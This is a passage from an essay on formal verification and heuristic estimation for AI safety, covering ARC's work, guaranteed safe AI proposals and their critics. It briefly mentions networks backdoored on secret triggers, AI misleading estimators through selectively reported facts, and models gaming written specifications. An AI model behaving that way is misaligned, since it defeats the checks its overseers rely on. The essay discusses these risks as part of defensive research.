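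A language model on its own also differs from an arbitrary program. If it reads and writes a limited number of tokens and chooses them by a fixed rule, it always stops and has finitely many inputs. Running it on all of them would settle any precise claim about its outputs, so either a proof or a counterexample exists. Nobody knows whether there is a proof short enough to find and check. An agent that can run programs on other computers is harder to verify, because its effects also depend on those programs.

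The best argument for pessimism comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that supported Gross and colleagues' work on the Max-of-K networks. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), ARC calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to bound every interaction between parts of the network, including those that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question, and assume the worst about each. Most of these interactions probably cancel, but proving this means proving that they contain no hidden pattern, which is very hard. ARC gives the example of the digits of π. Everyone expects a tenth of them to be 0, but a proof seemed out of reach when ARC was writing.

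Optimists answer that engineers don't have to accept whatever network training produces. Steve Omohundro, who has co-written two proposals for provably safe AI, argues in a comment on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that engineers can design systems to be provably safe, so they don't need a method that works on every program. This leaves the question of whether a system designed this way can do what a language model does.

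### Estimating instead of proving

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose keeping the step-by-step reasoning of a proof but giving up its certainty. If we know the averages of two quantities X and Y but nothing about how they are related, we estimate the average of their product as

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

This is the presumption of independence. Anyone who notices a relation between X and Y can overturn it, and the estimate then changes.

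The two neurons of the absolute-value network, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), are a simple example. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, each neuron's output averages ¼, so the first estimate for the average of their product is ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. The neurons are never on together, so the true average is 0, and the estimate becomes exact once someone points this out.

Mathematicians often reason this way about prime numbers. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2. The same reasoning predicts equally many pairs that differ by 1. That is badly wrong, because one number in each such pair is even. For pairs that differ by 2, all the corrections Christiano and colleagues know of raise the estimate by only about 30%.

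An estimate like this avoids compounding worst cases, which weakened the shorter Max-of-K proofs. Suppose 10,000 errors, each +1 or −1, add up in a network's output. A proof that uses only their sizes must allow for a total of 10,000 in magnitude. If the signs are independent and equally likely, the total is typically around 100 in magnitude.

The method can also estimate the probability that a claim holds for every input. For example, we may want to know whether SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits, outputs all zeros for at least one 256-bit input. There are far too many inputs to try. If we treat the outputs as independent and random, each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, so the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

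There are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token texts, so an estimated failure rate of one in a trillion would still leave about 10³⁸ texts on which the model fails. The estimated rate would have to be far below 10⁻⁵⁰ for us to be fairly confident that there are none. Heuristic estimates are therefore better suited to predicting how often a model will fail on typical inputs than to ruling out every failure that an attacker might find.

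### What an estimate gives up

Unlike a valid proof, an estimate can change completely with new information. The presumption of independence is least trustworthy when someone has deliberately hidden a relation, for example by training a network to misbehave on a secret trigger phrase. ARC hopes to address this by building the explanation while the model trains, so that the explanation can account for how training selected the weights.

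Estimates are also vulnerable to selective evidence. Suppose an estimate is needed for the sum of 1,000 unpredictable values, each +1 or −1, which can be learned only by computing them. The sum is probably close to 0. Someone who computes the values but reports only 400 of the positive ones can raise the estimate to 400, even though every reported value is correct.

Letting two opponents argue doesn't fix this. Suppose instead that a third of the values are +2 and the rest are −1, so they still average 0. If one side reports 100 of the high values and the other reports 100 of the low ones, the estimate becomes 200 − 100 = 100, because each high value moves it twice as far as each low one. Christiano and colleagues think this happens only with badly behaved quantities, but they haven't proved it.

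They also didn't know of any estimation procedure that met all six of their basic requirements. Their best candidate sometimes gives a negative estimate for the average of a square, which can't be negative. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

### Results so far

ARC applied the approach to the Max-of-K transformer, roughly following the cubic proof but approximating the error terms instead of bounding them. The resulting estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds were. This comparison was possible because the true accuracy was already known. For a network too large to enumerate, sampling could partly check the estimates, but not for very rare failures.

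The strongest numerical results are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from the distribution of the inputs and works through the network one layer at a time. It estimates the average of each neuron, then how pairs of neurons vary together, and then, if there is enough computing time, the joint behaviour of groups of three or four. It mostly ignores that of larger groups.

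For networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, their best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as running random inputs and averaging the outputs. With four hidden layers, they were between 10 and 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, although their theory predicts that it would outperform sampling again in a wider network.

The method could matter most for safety when estimating the probability of rare events. An event that happens once in 570,000 runs will probably not appear in 5,695 random samples. With about the same computation, the method estimated such probabilities to within 30%, and it outperformed sampling down to probabilities nearly 100 times lower.

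These guarantees are for randomly drawn weights, and training makes weights far from random. The researchers successfully used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, though this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that a version for trained networks would need to separate the structure created by training from the remaining randomness.

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows that even tiny trained networks are hard to analyze. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and then output the position of the second-largest.

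| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Full explanation |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Nearly full explanation, with estimates about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial explanation, with no competitive estimate |

ARC explained the smallest network by working through its six linear regions, much as a complete verifier would. In four of them, simple comparisons between coefficients show that the network's answer is right. In the other two, the coefficients on the two inputs differ by about one part in 2,000, so the network is wrong only when the inputs are almost equal. This analysis predicts one error in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Larger networks have too many regions for this approach.

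In the network with 432 parameters, ARC identified the roles of five of the 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the small errors in ARC's description matter more for more complicated neurons. ARC says an estimate that matched sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough. A language model has billions of parameters, so this work is still very far from that scale.

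### A small checker around a large model

A different approach leaves the large model unverified and proves a property of a program that controls its output. Suppose an unknown network is supposed to return the largest of four tokens. A checker can block any answer that is not one of the four or is smaller than any of them. The combined system then never outputs a wrong maximum, whatever the input or the network's weights.

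A network adds nothing to the task of finding the maximum, because a program that finds it is as short as the checker. Checking a network's answers is worthwhile when they are hard to find but easy to check. Omohundro wants powerful models to supply a proof with every answer, and a simple "gatekeeper" to release the answer only if the proof is valid. He favours gatekeepers because he thinks direct verification is unlikely to be practical for transformers.

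Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend this idea to systems that act in the world. Their proposal has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or at least a proved limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

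The maximum checker needs no world model, because its property concerns only inputs and outputs. Proving that a turn won't cause a collision requires one, because the result depends on how aircraft move. The earlier work on climb and descent advisories already uses such a model. A small program could replace any advisory outside that work's set of safe actions, and the network would not need to be verified.

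Dalrymple and colleagues also want the system to watch for signs that the world model is wrong and to switch to a trusted backup controller if it finds any. Suppose a world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps within the model, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, that is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for 1,000. This is one reason they suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again.

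### Criticism of guaranteed safe AI

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that even with a world model and a specification, someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend that effort on studying the threats directly. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) argues for extreme scepticism about claims that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats.

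Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, responds in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025) that a world model needs to be sound but doesn't need to be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is vague, but it can support a valid proof if the prediction is true. Bound propagation also relies on bounds that are sound but not necessarily exact.

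A vague world model also has the weakness of loose bounds. One commenter asked Ammann how anyone could construct such a model of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for all of them. For a chatbot, though, the set would have to include nearly anything a reader might do after reading an answer. Almost no answer would then be provably harmless, so the checker would block nearly all of them. With a smaller set, the proof may not cover what people really do.

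Another commenter, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, complained that advocates cite narrow, well-understood domains to argue that the programme is feasible, but general AI to argue that it is important. He called the programme "vaporware" and said that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Others replied that the proposal was less than a year old and that several funded projects would test it.

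The point about monitoring seems wrong, because the proof depends on the world model and monitoring can reveal when that model fails. The complaint about domains is harder to answer. The most convincing examples are like aircraft control, where physics provides the world model. Omohundro's example is a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences on an approved list. The machine doesn't have to predict which sequences are dangerous, but it can't make a useful new one until a safety board adds it to the list. Such systems could prevent serious harm, but they don't provide a guarantee about a general-purpose assistant.

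### Checking short inputs and extrapolating

It may be possible to run a model on every input up to some short length. Finding no mistakes on those inputs would not prove that the model is safe on longer ones.

A simplified Max-of-K network might give each token 3.4 times as much attention as a token whose value is one lower, and output the value with the most total attention. This network is right on every sequence of up to four tokens. In the hardest case, one 40 and three 39s, the 40 gets 3.4 units of attention and the 39s get 3. In a five-token sequence of one 40 and four 39s, the 39s get 4 units, so the network wrongly outputs 39. Checking every four-token sequence doesn't reveal this failure, but anyone who knows the rule can predict it.

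To extend the result, we need a theorem about how the network handles each additional token. Two neurons in AlgZoo's 432-parameter network provide an example. If we round their weights to the nearest whole numbers and call their values p and q, reading a new number x changes them to

p′ = ReLU(p + q) and q′ = ReLU(x − p − q)

Suppose p + q equals M, the largest number read so far (or 0 if they were all negative). Then p′ is M, and q′ is x − M if x is larger than M and 0 otherwise. Their sum is therefore the larger of M and x, which is the new maximum. Since p and q both start at 0, by induction p + q is correct for a list of any length.

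The trained weights only approximate these whole numbers, and small differences can build up. If the weights that compute p′ were 1.01 instead of 1, the stored maximum would grow by 1% at every step that brought no new maximum. After ten such steps it would be about 10% too high, and after 1,000 it would be about 21,000 times its correct value. A proof for long lists must therefore also show that the errors stay small.

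Automata theory provides another way to extend a full check. Two machines that read one symbol at a time and have m and n internal states agree on all inputs if they agree on every input of up to m + n − 2 symbols. This works well if the number of states is small. But a recurrent network with 16 neurons of 8 bits each can have 2¹²⁸ states, so the check could have to cover inputs about 3 × 10³⁸ symbols long. A transformer keeps values for every earlier token, and each new token can interact with all of them, so its state has no fixed size.

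### Letting AI write the proofs

People took months to find some of the explanations behind compact proofs, so AI is a natural candidate for this work. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training one system to translate mathematical texts into formal statements and another to try to prove them, using a proof checker to check each attempt. In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and AI systems have since passed that level.

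A user can check a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, because a checker rejects invalid proofs and can be a few hundred lines of code. Heuristic arguments lack this advantage, because an AI could mislead an estimator by choosing which facts to report. This is a strong reason to prefer proofs where possible if AI is to do most of the work.

AI already does parts of the job, as with the networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified and the verifier Vibecheck. But neither project includes the hardest step, working out what an unfamiliar trained network does and turning that into a short proof. The certified networks had a known design from the start, and Vibecheck is a general search program.

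An automated search for explanations also needs a way to score them. ARC proposes counting "surprise" in bits and illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs "true". Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs contributes one bit of surprise. The circuit always outputs "true" because one half is the negation of the other, and the final gate outputs "true" if either half does. This explanation contributes 23 bits of surprise, one for each detail that has to match, and leaves nothing unexplained. In 2024 ARC planned to search for low-surprise explanations of neural networks by gradient descent, the method that also trains the networks.

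Better provers reduce the labour of finding a proof, but they can't find a short one if none exists. Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is usually no short proof for claims that are true only because no underlying structure makes them false. Their example is a function that outputs 0 or 1 with no apparent pattern. It is almost certainly true that, for every N above 100, more than 1% of the function's first N outputs are 1s, but any proof would seem to need a pattern in the function. A claim over a finite domain can always be proved or refuted by checking every case, but Christiano and colleagues consider such a proof a poor explanation, because it is just as surprising that every case passes as that the claim is true.

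AI could provide evidence about which obstacle matters more. If a strong prover found a short, tight proof for AlgZoo's 432-parameter network, that would show that the obstacle there was labour. A failure would be harder to interpret, since a later prover might succeed.

AI can also replace the network with a verifiable program. Dalrymple and colleagues mention extracting the algorithm that a network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code. The proof would then apply only to the new program, and someone would have to check that the program is as capable as the network.

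### Writing down what to prove

For a list t₁, …, t₄, the property "returns the maximum" means that the answer s is one of the four tokens and that s ≥ tᵢ for every i. Nobody can yet write down "is honest" or "does no harm" this way.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim. They prove that a system cannot be safe in this sense if people assume it is safe and it always matches or exceeds human ability. The definition is precise, but a system that never says anything would satisfy it. It also differs from ordinary honesty, since someone can be honest but mistaken, or dishonestly mislead people with true statements.

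We could instead require that a model never state what it believes to be false. A verifier would then need to reliably read the model's beliefs from its weights and internal values, which Dalrymple and colleagues point out is difficult for systems whose workings nobody understands.

Ruling out harm is harder still, because harm depends on what happens after the model produces its output. A commenter on Dickson's essay gives the example of a program that exchanges ordinary messages with a database server over the internet. Those messages might trigger an unknown bug. To prove that the program does no damage, its developers would have to describe every system it might affect, including the unknown bugs. The commenter expects the same problem to be far worse in biology.

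Another option is to learn the specification from examples of what people approve of. But many different specifications usually fit the same examples, and a learned specification is often another neural network that nobody can interpret. A proof that a model satisfies it would be only as reliable as that second network.

AI might help by finding cases in which two definitions of harm disagree, so that people can decide which is closer to what they mean. But Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so once a system optimises against it. A capable model could satisfy the written property in every case and still cause harm in cases that its writers did not anticipate.
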